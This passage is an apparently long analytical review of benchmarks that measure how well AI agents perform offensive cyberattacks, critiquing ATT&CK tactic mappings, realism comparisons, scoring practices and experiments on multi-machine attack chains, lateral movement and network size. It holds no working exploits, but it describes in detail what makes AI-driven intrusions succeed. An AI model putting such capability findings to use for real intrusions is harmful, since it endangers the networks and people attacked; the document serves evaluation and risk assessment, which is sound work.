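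The technique Hijack Execution Flow accounts for 24 of the 211 labels. In ATT&CK it means interfering with how an operating system finds and loads programs, for example so that a malicious file runs in place of a legitimate one. An intruder can use this to keep a foothold, and ATT&CK at the time listed the technique under Persistence, Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion. NYU CTF Bench has 39 pwn puzzles, in which solvers often make a program jump to instructions they choose, and security specialists also call this hijacking the flow of execution. The labels probably reflect this similar wording, because a solver has no reason to keep a foothold when the puzzle ends as soon as they read the flag.

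This has a large effect on the audit's figures because Hijack Execution Flow supplies 24 of about 30 Persistence labels and most of the Privilege Escalation labels. Without it, NYU CTF Bench's post-compromise share falls from 25% to about 11%. Missotten and colleagues write that the benchmark's persistence figure "likely reflects categorical mapping of challenge mechanics" rather than the persistence an intruder needs in a company network. However, they left the figure in the table, where it makes the benchmark look more balanced than it is.

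Correcting this label would strengthen the audit's conclusion, and relabelling "binpwn" would do so to a lesser extent. Moving some of AI-Pentest-Benchmark's reconnaissance steps to Discovery would reduce its initial-compromise share without changing its post-compromise share. The errors are therefore not all of one kind, and estimating their overall effect requires checking each task.

### Environments and targets

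Missotten and colleagues also compare ten benchmarks, including the six above, by the number of environments and the average number of targets in each. The benchmarks range from NYU CTF Bench, with 200 environments that are mostly single services or files, to MHBench, with ten environments of dozens of machines each. Because designers have limited time and money, they tend to build either many small environments or a few large ones. Missotten and colleagues would prioritize larger environments because they think those with few targets cannot properly test what happens after a break-in.

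Benchmarks with more environments do not necessarily cover more tactics. NYU CTF Bench's 200 environments have labels under 12 tactics, but two of those tactics have only one label each, which the audit rounds to 0%. 3CB covers 13 tactics with 15 environments. AI-Pentest-Benchmark has 13 machines and 152 steps but covers only 6 tactics. Many of its steps repeat the same kind of work on a different machine, such as scanning ports or looking through a website. These counts show that repetition exists, but measuring how far it distorts a model's score requires an experiment.

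Counting tactics reveals little about an attack, as a comparison of 3CB and GoAD shows. 3CB has labels under 13 tactics and GoAD under only 4, but 3CB has about one target per scenario and its challenges are independent, so a password the model finds in one is of no use in the next. GoAD is a connected Windows network in which a password from one machine may give access to another. Four-fifths of GoAD's labels are for Credential Access and Discovery, roughly as expected for an intruder who is already inside a network and trying to get further in.

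*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of AI penetration testing, rates GoAD as closer to a real company's Active Directory network than single machines or container-based tests are, based on its layout and the variety of possible attacks. Happe and Cito's network is still simplified and has deliberate weaknesses. 3CB is better for finding out which individual skills a model lacks, despite its simplicity, but GoAD's four tactics are more useful than 3CB's thirteen for assessing the risk that a model could take over a company's Windows accounts.

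### The claim that post-compromise work is underrepresented

If an even spread across ATT&CK's fourteen tactics is the standard, the audit's table does not show much underrepresentation of post-compromise tactics. The four post-compromise tactics would receive 29% under an even spread. 3CB and MHBench are above that share, AutoAttacker is less than a point below it, and the average over all six benchmarks is 25.5%. Initial compromise averages 24%, slightly more than its even share of 21%, but only because of AI-Pentest-Benchmark. Without that benchmark, the averages are 28% for post-compromise and 15% for initial compromise, so the other five are, if anything, short of initial-compromise tasks.

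The choice of groups has an even larger effect. GoAD starts the model inside the network, so everything the model does there is post-compromise in the ordinary sense. Its post-compromise share in the table is only 10% because Credential Access and Discovery belong to neither group. Counting them as post-compromise would raise GoAD to 90%, MHBench to 70%, 3CB and NYU CTF Bench to 47%, AutoAttacker to 45% and AI-Pentest-Benchmark to 22%. The post-compromise group would then have six tactics, which would make up 43% of an even spread, and five of the six benchmarks would exceed that share.

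That alternative is too generous, since attackers also guess passwords before they have a foothold, and a puzzle about breaking a cipher can count as Credential Access. But it is at least as reasonable as a grouping that leaves out most of what happens in an assumed-breach test. The post-compromise group also excludes Exfiltration and Impact, although attackers usually steal or destroy a company's data at the end of an attack.

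Missotten and colleagues want benchmarks to give the most weight to the tactics attackers spend the most effort on, rather than cover all tactics evenly. They cite an estimate that attackers spend about 80% of their operational time on lateral movement. If that is right, even MHBench's 11% for Lateral Movement looks far too low.

The 80% figure comes from a white paper published by Smokescreen Technologies in 2016. According to the audit's reference list, the paper's web address no longer works, so readers can't easily find out whether the company measured the figure or guessed it, which attacks it looked at, or what it counted as lateral movement. It could well have used the term for everything between the foothold and the final goal, which would include several other ATT&CK tactics. Even a reliable figure for time would not translate directly into a share of tasks, because a single lateral-movement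 task can take longer than ten quick scans.

The audit's other support is more recent. Missotten and colleagues cite figures from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google:

- The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays in a network before anyone notices, was 11 days in 2024. In 2014 it was 205 days.
- The average time-to-exploit was five days in 2023.

They take these figures to mean that attackers can get in quickly and spend longer on the rest of the attack. They add that many intruders get caught before reaching their goal, so a complete attack would take several times longer than the dwell time suggests.

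I would expect getting in to be quick in many cases, but these figures are poor evidence of how attackers divide their work.

Time-to-exploit is the time between a software maker releasing a patch and somebody exploiting the flaw. It measures how fast attackers start using new flaws, not how long they spend trying to get into a particular company. Dwell time includes days on which the intruder does nothing, and it has fallen by about 95% since 2014, which is a reason to be wary of any proportion from 2016.

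In the expert survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, by contrast, the stages up to and including exploitation account on average for about 73% of the cost of an attack, and everything afterwards for about 27%. Both estimates can be true, because the survey's figures are for cost and the white paper's is for time, and some of the surveyed attacks needed expensive custom malware. Neither estimate is solid enough to determine what percentage of a benchmark's tasks should come after the foothold.

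There is much better support for the narrower claim that the benchmarks with the most tasks contain almost no lateral movement. NYU CTF Bench, AI-Pentest-Benchmark and 3CB have 367 tasks between them, and only one, a 3CB challenge, is labeled Lateral Movement. This is unsurprising because most of the tasks have no second machine to move to. The count doesn't depend on how attackers spend their time or how anyone groups the tactics.

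### What a mapping leaves out

Missotten and colleagues acknowledge that a mapping does not capture how tasks depend on one another. If MHBench's Equifax scenario were split into separate exercises for exploiting a web server, finding a password in a file, logging in to a database and copying out some records, the labels and percentages would stay the same. But the model would no longer have to notice that the password matters, remember it and work out where to use it.

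A mapping also describes what an attack requires without showing which parts the model carries out. When Singer and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 an ordinary command line, it obtained at least one critical asset, such as a key machine or sensitive data, in 3 of MHBench's 40 networks. They then connected the same model to Incalmo, a system in which the model chooses high-level tasks, such as infecting a machine, and specialised programs execute them, and it succeeded in 37. The networks and their ATT&CK labels were identical, but Incalmo's programs did much of the technical work of lateral movement. The result is good evidence that this model could plan such attacks with suitable tools, but weaker evidence that it could perform each technique itself.

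The percentages also don't reflect whether a scenario includes defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reuses eight MHBench scenarios and, in two of them, adds AI agents that defend the network while another model attacks it. One setup places a defender on every machine, for a total of 30 in the larger network. Adding defenders changes the attacker's task considerably, but an audit based on the original attack path would map the scenario to the same ATT&CK techniques as before.

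Missotten and colleagues call a mapping the "minimum prerequisite" for comparing benchmarks, and they make three main recommendations:

1. Researchers should put more emphasis on what follows the break-in.
2. They should test connected chains of attack in place of separate tasks. A benchmark that tests persistence, for example, should also give the model somewhere to go with its foothold.
3. They should report coverage in a standard and open way, using established frameworks.

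For the third, the team suggests a document like the model cards that accompany some AI models, with a detailed description of the test environment. The audit's own difficulties support this recommendation more strongly than the others. Missotten and colleagues had to work with labels from four sources of varying quality, and a published label for every task would have made the problems with 3CB and NYU CTF Bench much easier to spot.

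There seems to be no 2026 ATT&CK audit of cyber-offense benchmarks that updates these figures. The nearest equivalent, *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), sorts attacks on language models, rather than attacks by them, into a grid of 24 cells by target and technique. It finds that six public benchmarks leave at least 18 cells untested. It also reports a check that Missotten and colleagues do not, in which a language model reclassified 200 of the attacks and agreed with the original choice of target in 94.5% of cases. A similar check on the six cyber-offense benchmarks would show how much of the table depends on who did the labelling.

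New benchmarks have begun to fill some of the gaps. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) is devoted to Persistence, which has 0% in three of the audit's six rows. Its designers match its seven task categories to ATT&CK techniques. They describe the placement of one category, Hijack Execution Flow, under Persistence as "historical", carried over from version 17 of ATT&CK, so an auditor using the current version could count the same tasks under a different tactic.

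## Reviews that compare the realism of benchmarks

Reviewers compare the realism of benchmarks using descriptions rather than scores, because benchmarks rarely share tasks, scoring rules or even a definition of success. They look at how many machines the model can reach, where the vulnerabilities came from, whether anyone defends the network, and what the model has to achieve. Readers can check many of these features in a benchmark's documentation, but others, such as whether a network is "enterprise-like", are matters of judgment.

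### A review of 18 testbeds

*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examines 19 papers that first appeared between July 2023 and February 2025. The papers describe 18 AI systems for penetration testing (attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and the testbeds, or sets of machines and tasks, that researchers tested them on. Happe and Cito co-wrote three of the 19 papers.

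By their count, seven testbeds reused existing CTF cases, ten were new, and one combined two earlier benchmarks. But three of the ten classed as new (NYU CTF Bench, Cybench and AI-Pentest-Benchmark) also reuse material from hacking competitions or VulnHub, so at least ten of the 18 testbeds use puzzles or practice machines made for human players and students.

Practice machines often contain several flaws that nobody has fully documented. Happe first tested models on a single Linux practice machine, but they kept taking the same easy route to administrator privileges. He and his colleagues then built a separate machine for each type of flaw, which made the results easier to interpret but the machines less like a real server. By contrast, results from the practice network GoAD are harder to interpret because it has dozens of possible attack paths and no authoritative list of them. Testers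 can count the accounts and machines a model takes over but can't say what share of the possible attacks it found.

In all but two of the testbeds, GoAD and the test networks of Singer and colleagues, the model attacks a single machine. AutoAttacker's testbed also has a network, and Missotten and colleagues treated it as one, but Happe and Cito count it as single-host because each task concerns only one machine. Both choices are defensible. The review's table also has a probable copying error, because its entry for Singer and colleagues lists 13 VulnHub tasks with 152 vulnerabilities, almost exactly the figures for AI-Pentest-Benchmark.

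None of the testbeds has anyone defending it. Happe and Cito also point out that real exploits can fail at random or crash the target, which may prevent the rest of the attack. Real networks, they add, have employees whose habits an intruder can exploit at certain times of day. Designers usually leave these things out because they want a test to run the same way each time.

All the papers report whether the model succeeded or failed at each task, but only six track intermediate steps, and they don't agree on what a step is. The review's main recommendations are:

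- Build attacks with several dependent steps, and document every vulnerability in the testbed.
- Decide whose work the test represents. Security researchers reverse-engineer programs and write exploits, while penetration testers mostly look for misconfigurations and known flaws. Only 19 of NYU CTF Bench's 200 tasks are web penetration testing.
- Randomise names, passwords and file paths, and include canaries, which are unique strings that help to reveal whether a benchmark has entered a model's training data.
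- Provide a baseline from people or from automated tools.
- Define intermediate steps by their results. A checker that looks for a particular tool will miss a model that uses the tool's successor.
- Run each model at least five times, with a limit of at least 32 steps per run.

The last recommendation is the weakest, because Happe and Cito based both numbers on averages from the papers they reviewed. Those averages reflect common practice, which may not be enough for a reliable estimate. If a model succeeds half the time, more than a third of five-run tests will show either at most one success or at least four.

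### Sorting testbeds by type

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* sorts testbeds into five types and lists the conclusions that each type can't support. Its examples include PentestEval, which has 346 tasks that each cover one stage of a penetration test, and CVE-Bench, which has 40 web applications with real vulnerabilities. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

| Type | Example | What it can measure | What it can't establish |
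|---|---|---|---|
| CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Skill in particular techniques | Planning of a complete attack |
| Single host, end to end | AI-Pentest-Benchmark | A sustained attack on one machine | Lateral movement |
| Multi-host network | MHBench, GoAD | Moving between machines and keeping track of access | Performance in large company networks generally |
| CVE exploitation | CVE-Bench | Exploiting a specific known flaw | Strategy across a complete attack |
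| Stage-specific | PentestEval | Which stage a model finds hardest | Carrying out a whole attack unaided |

Some of these limits follow logically from a test's design. A test with one machine can't show lateral movement, whatever the score. Other limits are predictions that need testing. CTF scores might predict how well models plan attacks on networks, even though no CTF task involves a network, and only an experiment that runs the same models on both kinds of task could show whether they do. The review's own experiment can't show this, because it compares 15 AI systems using only challenges from XBOW, a set the review classes as CTF. By the review's own standard, the resulting ranking is weak evidence of which system would do best inside a company's network.

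The types are also based on different criteria. Two depend on the number of machines, one on where the flaws came from, and one on how much of the attack the test includes. AutoPenBench and PACEbench each appear under two types because each includes different kinds of tasks.

Other reviews classify benchmarks differently. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, cover 81 papers, 19 of them on benchmarks, and sort benchmarks into CTF, CVE exploitation and "full-scope". They call PentestEval full-scope, the type they consider closest to real conditions, because its tasks together make up a whole penetration test. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* classifies it as stage-specific because the model never has to get from one stage to the next unaided. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, place it among tests with more realistic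 workflows but object that it rewards models for reproducing a workflow the designers chose. The three reviews broadly agree on what PentestEval contains but disagree about which feature matters most.

He and colleagues also describe two drawbacks of realism. Full-scope tests are expensive to build, so they tend to have few tasks, and models have scored so low on them that it is hard to tell one system from another. Stronger models will fix the problem of low scores but not the shortage of tasks.

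### A comparison table by a benchmark's designers

Designers of new benchmarks often publish a table comparing their work with earlier tests. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes one for AgentCyberRange, Fudan University's benchmark of web applications and simulated company networks. The table covers six features, each rated or counted. In it, "post-exploitation" means post-compromise work. The Last Ones is the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step company network.

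The version below merges the paper's ratings of "partially supported" and "fully supported" into "yes", and adds a column on what each size counts.

| Benchmark | Web exploitation | Post-exploitation | Real environment | Zero-day | Open | Size | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 13 | Practice machines |
| XBOW | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 104 | Challenges |
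| The Last Ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 32 | Steps of one attack |
| AgentCyberRange | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 266 | Vulnerabilities plus machines |

The sizes are not comparable. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the figure for The Last Ones counts attack steps while the others count "benchmark instances", but the instances also differ. AgentCyberRange's 266 is the sum of 110 vulnerabilities in web applications and 156 machines in internal networks, where some services have no vulnerability by design. If environments were counted instead, XBOW would be the largest with 104, followed by AgentCyberRange with 23 (15 applications and 8 networks), PentestGPT with 13 and The Last Ones with 1. Counting steps would raise PentestGPT's figure, since Happe and Cito list 182 vulnerabilities or sub-steps for its 13 machines.

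*Hackers or Hallucinators?* has the same problem in its own table of benchmarks. The table lists 5 environments for GoAD and 10 for MHBench, but it counts the individual machines in GoAD's single network and whole networks for MHBench.

AgentCyberRange is also the only benchmark in the table with a "yes" in every column. This is unsurprising, because its designers chose the columns, presumably based on the gaps in earlier tests that they built the benchmark to fill. The individual ratings can still be accurate, but the overall impression depends on what the table leaves out. It has no column for simulated employees, human baselines or whether defenders respond to the attack, although some of AgentCyberRange's networks do include defences.

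The table also omits MHBench, which has open code, up to 40 networks and plenty of post-compromise work. If it were included, AgentCyberRange would no longer be the only open benchmark with a "yes" for post-exploitation. Cybench, CyberGym and ExploitGym have rows, but every cell is marked "not applicable" on the grounds that they don't test cyberattacks. That distinction is reasonable, but it leaves the size column without the two largest benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitGym, which have 1,507 and 898 tasks according to He and colleagues.

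Two of the ratings need careful interpretation. Liu and colleagues define post-exploitation to include gaining higher privileges, and they mark it as unsupported for PentestGPT. But PentestGPT's machines come from Hack The Box and VulnHub, where attackers often have to gain higher privileges after breaking in. The zero-day rating holds only for a limited time, because once an open benchmark publishes the vulnerabilities it uses, vendors can patch them and future models can learn about them.

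Comparison tables that favor the work they appear in are common. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) introduces TermiBench, a set of 30 known vulnerabilities in 25 services. Its table distinguishes TermiBench from other benchmarks by three criteria, which are that it requires full control of a machine, runs several services at once and gives the model little initial information. There are good reasons for all three, but another designer could have chosen different criteria. Surveys include such tables too. One by He and colleagues compares six surveys on six topics, and only their own gets full marks on all of them.

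### Why scores don't rank benchmarks

In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) list the best published result on each of a range of security benchmarks. They warn readers not to rank results across benchmarks, because each result is a reference within its own benchmark and a fair comparison needs matched settings.

The table by He and colleagues gives a 64% success rate for GPT-4o on AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-testing tasks. They explain that the model had human assistance, and that it managed 21% working alone. Comparing the 64% with an unassisted result on another benchmark would measure the human's contribution along with the model's.

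The number of attempts also changes the result. Many benchmarks report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k. A model that solves a task 10% of the time therefore scores 41% with five attempts and 65% with ten. The 19 benchmarks in the survey by He and colleagues use one to ten attempts, and some score partial progress instead.

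The information the model receives also affects results. The survey by He and colleagues reports that, in one test of 15 known vulnerabilities, GPT-4 exploited 87% when it had the CVE description and 7% when it did not. The best system on CVE-Bench also had descriptions but exploited at most 12.5%. The survey concludes from such results that agents exploit fewer than 15% of real vulnerabilities even with descriptions, but its own 87% figure contradicts this. The two tests used different vulnerabilities and different criteria for success, so neither figure is a general rate for real vulnerabilities.

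He and colleagues also average the best scores from each year. It was 30% for 2023, 25% a year later and under 15% for 2025 and 2026 together, a decline that they present alongside a shift to larger and more realistic tests. The 2023 average comes from a single benchmark. More importantly, a low score isn't evidence of realism, since a model can fail at an obscure cryptography puzzle just as completely as it fails against a well-defended network.

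Conde and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Ethiack, propose scoring systems more uniformly by counting the genuine vulnerabilities each one reports. Experts first list the known vulnerabilities in a target. A language model then matches each reported finding to the list, and an algorithm pairs findings with vulnerabilities one to one, so duplicates don't raise the score. Experts regularly review the unmatched findings, because some will be real vulnerabilities missing from the list.

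This would let researchers compare several AI systems on the same complex target without a flag or a prescribed route. It wouldn't make two targets equivalent, since one may have more flaws or an incomplete list of them. It also measures success by a penetration tester's goal of finding as many flaws as possible, whereas an intruder may need only one.

### From capability to risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two researchers at Cisco, make a broader objection in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, which would apply even to a perfectly realistic test. They divide risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating its consequences. A capability test identifies a hazard and gives some evidence of its frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a model that works. But frequency also depends on whether the model saves attackers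 money, lets them attack more victims at once, requires little expertise and gets past existing defences. Consequences depend on who the attackers are and whether the model makes new kinds of attack possible.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as an example. Language models write convincing emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Another organisation's phishing count fell sharply when a provider of free web domains closed its programme. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing the email was probably never the bottleneck. The evidence is only suggestive, because slow adoption could also explain the figures, as they acknowledge, and attack counts don't show whether each attack became more effective.

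Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask, none of them about lateral movement. The models agreed to answer at least 90% of the questions, and the best answered 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda nevertheless judged the risk moderate, reasoning that such help speeds up known techniques but does not let novices carry out whole attacks. They did not measure adoption or harm to test that judgement.

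The main reply is that a capability test is only one input to a risk assessment. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) acknowledges that no existing cyber benchmark links its scores to a concrete threat, such as autonomous ransomware. To make that link, it proposes using a risk model to break an attack into steps and asking experts to estimate how much an AI model of a given ability would raise the chance of success at each step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) develops a similar approach in which language models stand in for some of the experts. It checks, for example, whether the simulated experts can predict how hard Cybench tasks are and whether their estimates change sensibly when defences improve.

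This reply answers the objection in principle, but it makes realism more important. If a benchmark leaves out defenders and the experts don't correct for that, the error carries over into the risk estimate. The checks on simulated experts test whether their estimates are coherent, which is easier than showing that the estimates predict attacks.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider the reply that broad testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous. They accept that their framework is incomplete but argue that researchers with limited time still have to choose what to test. Both points seem right, which suggests using cheap, broad tests for monitoring and expensive, realistic ones for the threats that look most serious.

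### Features that reviewers can compare

Reviewers can already compare quite a lot without agreeing on a definition of realism. For each benchmark, they can record:

- how many machines the model can reach in one environment, and their operating systems
- whether the flaws come from real products
- whether any defences are running
- what information and human help the model receives
- how many attempts it gets, and what counts as success
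- whether other researchers can download and run the test

This list should include ATT&CK shares only where every task has a published label. The counts also need a stated unit, because figures such as 266 and 32 are hard to interpret without one.

Labels such as "real environment", "full-scope" and "partially supported" depend on judgement, and so does any overall ranking. Most people would accept that one benchmark is more realistic than another if it is at least as close to real conditions on every recorded feature and closer on some. Usually, though, each benchmark is more realistic on some features. GoAD has a connected Windows network but no defenders, while some PACEbench tasks put a working firewall in front of the target but involve much simpler networks. Someone worried about intruders taking over company accounts would reasonably prefer GoAD, and someone worried about attacks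 on protected websites would prefer PACEbench.

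## Experiments on repeated and isolated environments

A benchmark with a thousand environments isn't necessarily broader than one with ten, because many of the thousand may be close copies of one another, as Missotten and colleagues warned. Deliberate copies are still useful, because researchers can change one feature of an environment and keep everything else fixed. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with RangeBench, a set of 1,148 cyber ranges published in August 2026.

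### What the 1,148 ranges contain

The RangeFactory software builds cyber ranges from existing exercises, each with one publicly known vulnerability. AI agents first attack every exercise separately and record what the attack requires and what access it gives. The software then links three exercises into a chain, so that breaking into one machine makes the next reachable, and puts them in a three-layer, company-style network. Jiang and colleagues kept a range only if DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with instructions for each exploit, could complete the whole attack. Of 460 candidate chains, 287 passed.

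Each chain appears in four networks, with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. The three vulnerable machines and their order stay the same, and only the background machines change. The size of the benchmark therefore depends heavily on what one counts:

| Unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Ranges | 1,148 |
| Ordered chains of three vulnerabilities | 287 |
| Vulnerable exercises used | 213 |
| Software products | 113 |
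| Network templates | 5 |
| Shapes of attack path | 1 (three machines in a line) |

On average, each exercise appears in four chains and therefore in sixteen ranges. A model that knows nothing about one product could fail all sixteen.

Automatic construction does ease the shortage of multi-machine tests. He and colleagues say this shortage makes statistical comparisons unreliable. Once the separate exercises were ready, RangeFactory took an average of 16.2 minutes to set up a candidate range and try the attack once. An audit of 150 accepted ranges found that in 146 of them, the vulnerabilities still behaved as they had in the original exercises.

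But more ranges of this type would not add new kinds of attack. In every one, the model exploits a known flaw in a network service, uses that access to reach a second service, and then does the same to reach a third. Jiang and colleagues say they do not claim to cover Windows domains, cloud account systems or attacks that branch. All the ranges run in Linux containers, and none tests whether a model can discover a new vulnerability. The set also excludes ranges that the guided model failed to complete, although some of them were possible. Another model, Kimi-K3, completed 12 of the 150 rejected ranges that the team gave it.

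Confusing ranges with chains would also make the results look more precise than they are. Jiang and colleagues treat the 287 chains as independent units, which gives each model's score a margin of error of 8 percentage points. Treating all 1,148 ranges as independent would have halved the margin to 4 points without adding any new kind of evidence. Even 287 probably overstates the number of independent units, since the chains share vulnerabilities.

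### The effect of network size

The team tested three Chinese models (Kimi-K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. Each had one attempt per range, limited to 300 turns and one hour. To compare network sizes, the team gave the models a map of the network, a list of the target services, the vulnerability on each target and any passwords they needed. The table shows how often the models completed the whole attack.

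| Model | 7 machines | 12 machines | 31 machines | 50 machines | Rise in commands, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.9% | 50.2% | 70% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 36.0% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.9% | 37.6% | 34.1% | 30.6% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 29.0% | 25.8% | 22.5% | 19.2% | 51% |

All four lost about ten percentage points between the smallest and largest networks, and their successes took much more work. The same 287 chains appear at every network size, so harder vulnerabilities can't explain the drop.

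Jiang and colleagues are cautious about the drop. Their 95% bounds for Kimi-K3 run from a drop of 26.6 points to a rise of 5.4, so they include the possibility of no change. However, their method makes almost no assumptions and gives very wide bounds. A more standard calculation, which treats the chains as independent, puts the standard error of the drop at about 4 points, even if a chain's results on the small and large networks are uncorrelated. The drop is more than twice that, so it is probably real.

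The cause is less clear. On the largest networks, the median run took 57 minutes for Kimi-K3, 60 for GLM-5.2 and 64 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These times include some delays that did not count towards the one-hour limit, but many runs must have come close to it. A longer limit might have reduced the effect of network size considerably.

The TermiBench experiment compared unmatched sets of machines. *Shell or Nothing* describes the benchmark as 510 machines, but these contain only 30 different vulnerabilities, surrounded by up to seven harmless services. The researchers tested all 30 machines that had no harmless services and a separate random sample of 50 at each of four higher levels. With Qwen3-30B, their own system took control of 40% of the machines with no harmless services and 72% of those with seven. With DeepSeek-V3, the figure fell from 57% to 48%. Harmless services should not make a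 break-in easier, so the increase with Qwen3-30B may reflect different mixes of vulnerabilities in the samples or variation between runs. The design makes it hard to tell which.

### From the first breach to the end of the attack

RangeBench also records how far each run gets. Each of the three vulnerable machines holds a hidden objective, and the model has to reach them in order. The table gives results for models that received the same generous information as before, averaged over all four network sizes. Jiang and colleagues report the middle column only for Kimi-K3, but the other values in it can be calculated from each model's average progress along the chain.

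| Model | Reached first machine | Reached second | Reached third | Runs that breached the first but did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 64.2% | 55.7% | 24.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | about 50% | 41.2% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | about 45% | 36.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | about 31% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

A test with a single vulnerable machine would measure only the first column. Treating that score as the chance of a completed attack would overestimate every model, especially the weakest, GPT-5.6-Luna, which failed to finish almost half of the attacks it started successfully.

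Multiplying a model's success rate on the first machine across all three machines underestimates how many chains it completes. Kimi-K3 completed 56% of the chains, compared with a predicted 40% (0.738 × 0.738 × 0.738), and GPT-5.6-Luna completed 24%, compared with a predicted 9%. After reaching one machine, Kimi-K3 reached the next about 87% of the time at both later steps, and GPT-5.6-Luna did so about 70% and then 76% of the time. The models therefore did not get worse at each step, but their failures accumulated along the chain. The later rates are likely higher partly because runs that went wrong early, for example because the model refused or gave up, never reached the later machines. The vulnerabilities in the later positions may also have been easier.

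All three columns put the models in the same order. This is mild evidence that isolated tasks can rank models correctly even when they give little information about how often a whole attack would succeed. However, the comparison covers only four models, some with overlapping margins of error. The first step of a chain is also not quite an isolated task, because the model still faces the surrounding network and has one hour for all the steps.

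Information mattered more than either depth or network size. Jiang and colleagues used three levels:

- At the lowest, the model received only the entry address and the objective. Kimi-K3 completed 15.4% of attacks and GPT-5.6-Luna 4.5%.
- With a map of the network as well, they completed 20.1% and 6.6%.
- With the services, vulnerabilities and passwords added, they completed 55.7% and 23.5%.

At the lowest level, the model has about as much information as an intruder who has just chosen a victim, and at the highest, about as much as one who has already done the reconnaissance. The last step adds several kinds of information at once, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. A model may also remember a public vulnerability once it is given the name.

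The reported range of 24.5% to 47.0% for unfinished attacks applies only to the highest level. Records of Kimi-K3's runs, which the team saved as possible training data, allow the same calculation for the other levels. When given only the entry address and the objective, the model breached the first machine in about 46% of runs, but it failed to finish the attack in about two-thirds of those. A score based on the first breach would therefore be even more misleading for a less informed attacker.

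RangeBench's results don't show why the unfinished attacks stopped. The second or third vulnerability might have been harder to exploit, or the model might have lost track of its access, passwords or the layout of the network. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that separating these causes would require runs in which every model starts from the same ready-made foothold.

### Many targets at once

Most CTF benchmarks give a model one target, often with a short description, and the model can assume the target has a flaw. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) puts 40 vulnerable web services on one virtual machine and withholds the descriptions. The services come from six collections, including NYU CTF Bench, Hack The Box and Google's CTF. A model has to find the services, work out what each one does and retrieve as many flags as it can.

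| Model | Correct flags (of 40) | Wrong flags | Targets worked through | Average cost per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 2 | 40 | $3.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 0 | 40 | $2.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 31 | $5.16 |
| GPT 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 40 | $4.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 2 | 29 | $5.10 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 2 | 40 | $2.05 |

A one-target test tends to hide wrong flags. The models submitted 50 flags in total, and 7 were wrong. On a single puzzle a wrong flag is another failed attempt, but someone working through many systems also has to know which apparent successes are real. Gemini 3 Pro found the most flags and submitted two wrong ones, while DeepSeek V4 Pro found three fewer and submitted no wrong ones. Rani and colleagues leave repeated runs to future work, so small differences between the models deserve little weight.

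Isolated puzzles also don't show the effect of wasted effort, because the time a model spends on a puzzle it fails takes nothing away from the next one. In a separate experiment on budgets, CTFExplorer's software replaced an agent that ran out of money or had nothing left to try with a new one. In one set-up with GPT 5.2, it used an average of 1.2 agents on each target it solved and 8.1 on each one it abandoned. CTFExplorer counts 25 of the 40 targets as solved in that experiment but reports only seven correct flags for GPT 5.2 in its main results, so the experiment must define "solved" differently. Still, abandoned targets took more agents on average than solved ones in all six set-ups.

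CTFExplorer provides weaker evidence about how models choose between targets, which is what it was mainly designed to test. The software lists every service and sends a team of agents to each in turn. Each agent must stay with its assigned address, and a fixed rule determines when to give up on an unpromising target. Four of the six models worked through all 40 services. Much of the test is therefore closer to 40 separate puzzles without descriptions than to a free choice among 40 targets. All the services are also vulnerable, so a model never has to recognise that one is safe.

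Rani and colleagues do not report a control experiment in which the same models attack the same services one at a time, so the low scores could come from the format, the difficulty of the puzzles or the budget. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides one such comparison, with older models and a single vulnerability. Several models could exploit the vulnerability when it was on the only machine, but none could when other machines were present, even with a limit of 150 steps instead of 80. However, the paper describes the test inconsistently. Its text describes the other machines as harmless, but the test's label belongs to a category in which every machine is vulnerable.

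CTFExplorer includes two extra challenges, with five flags in total, in which the model must break into a public service and use it to reach a hidden one. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each found two flags, and the other four models each found one. Rani and colleagues attribute the missing flags mainly to the later stages, much as in RangeBench. Two challenges are too few to estimate a rate.

### The case for isolated tasks

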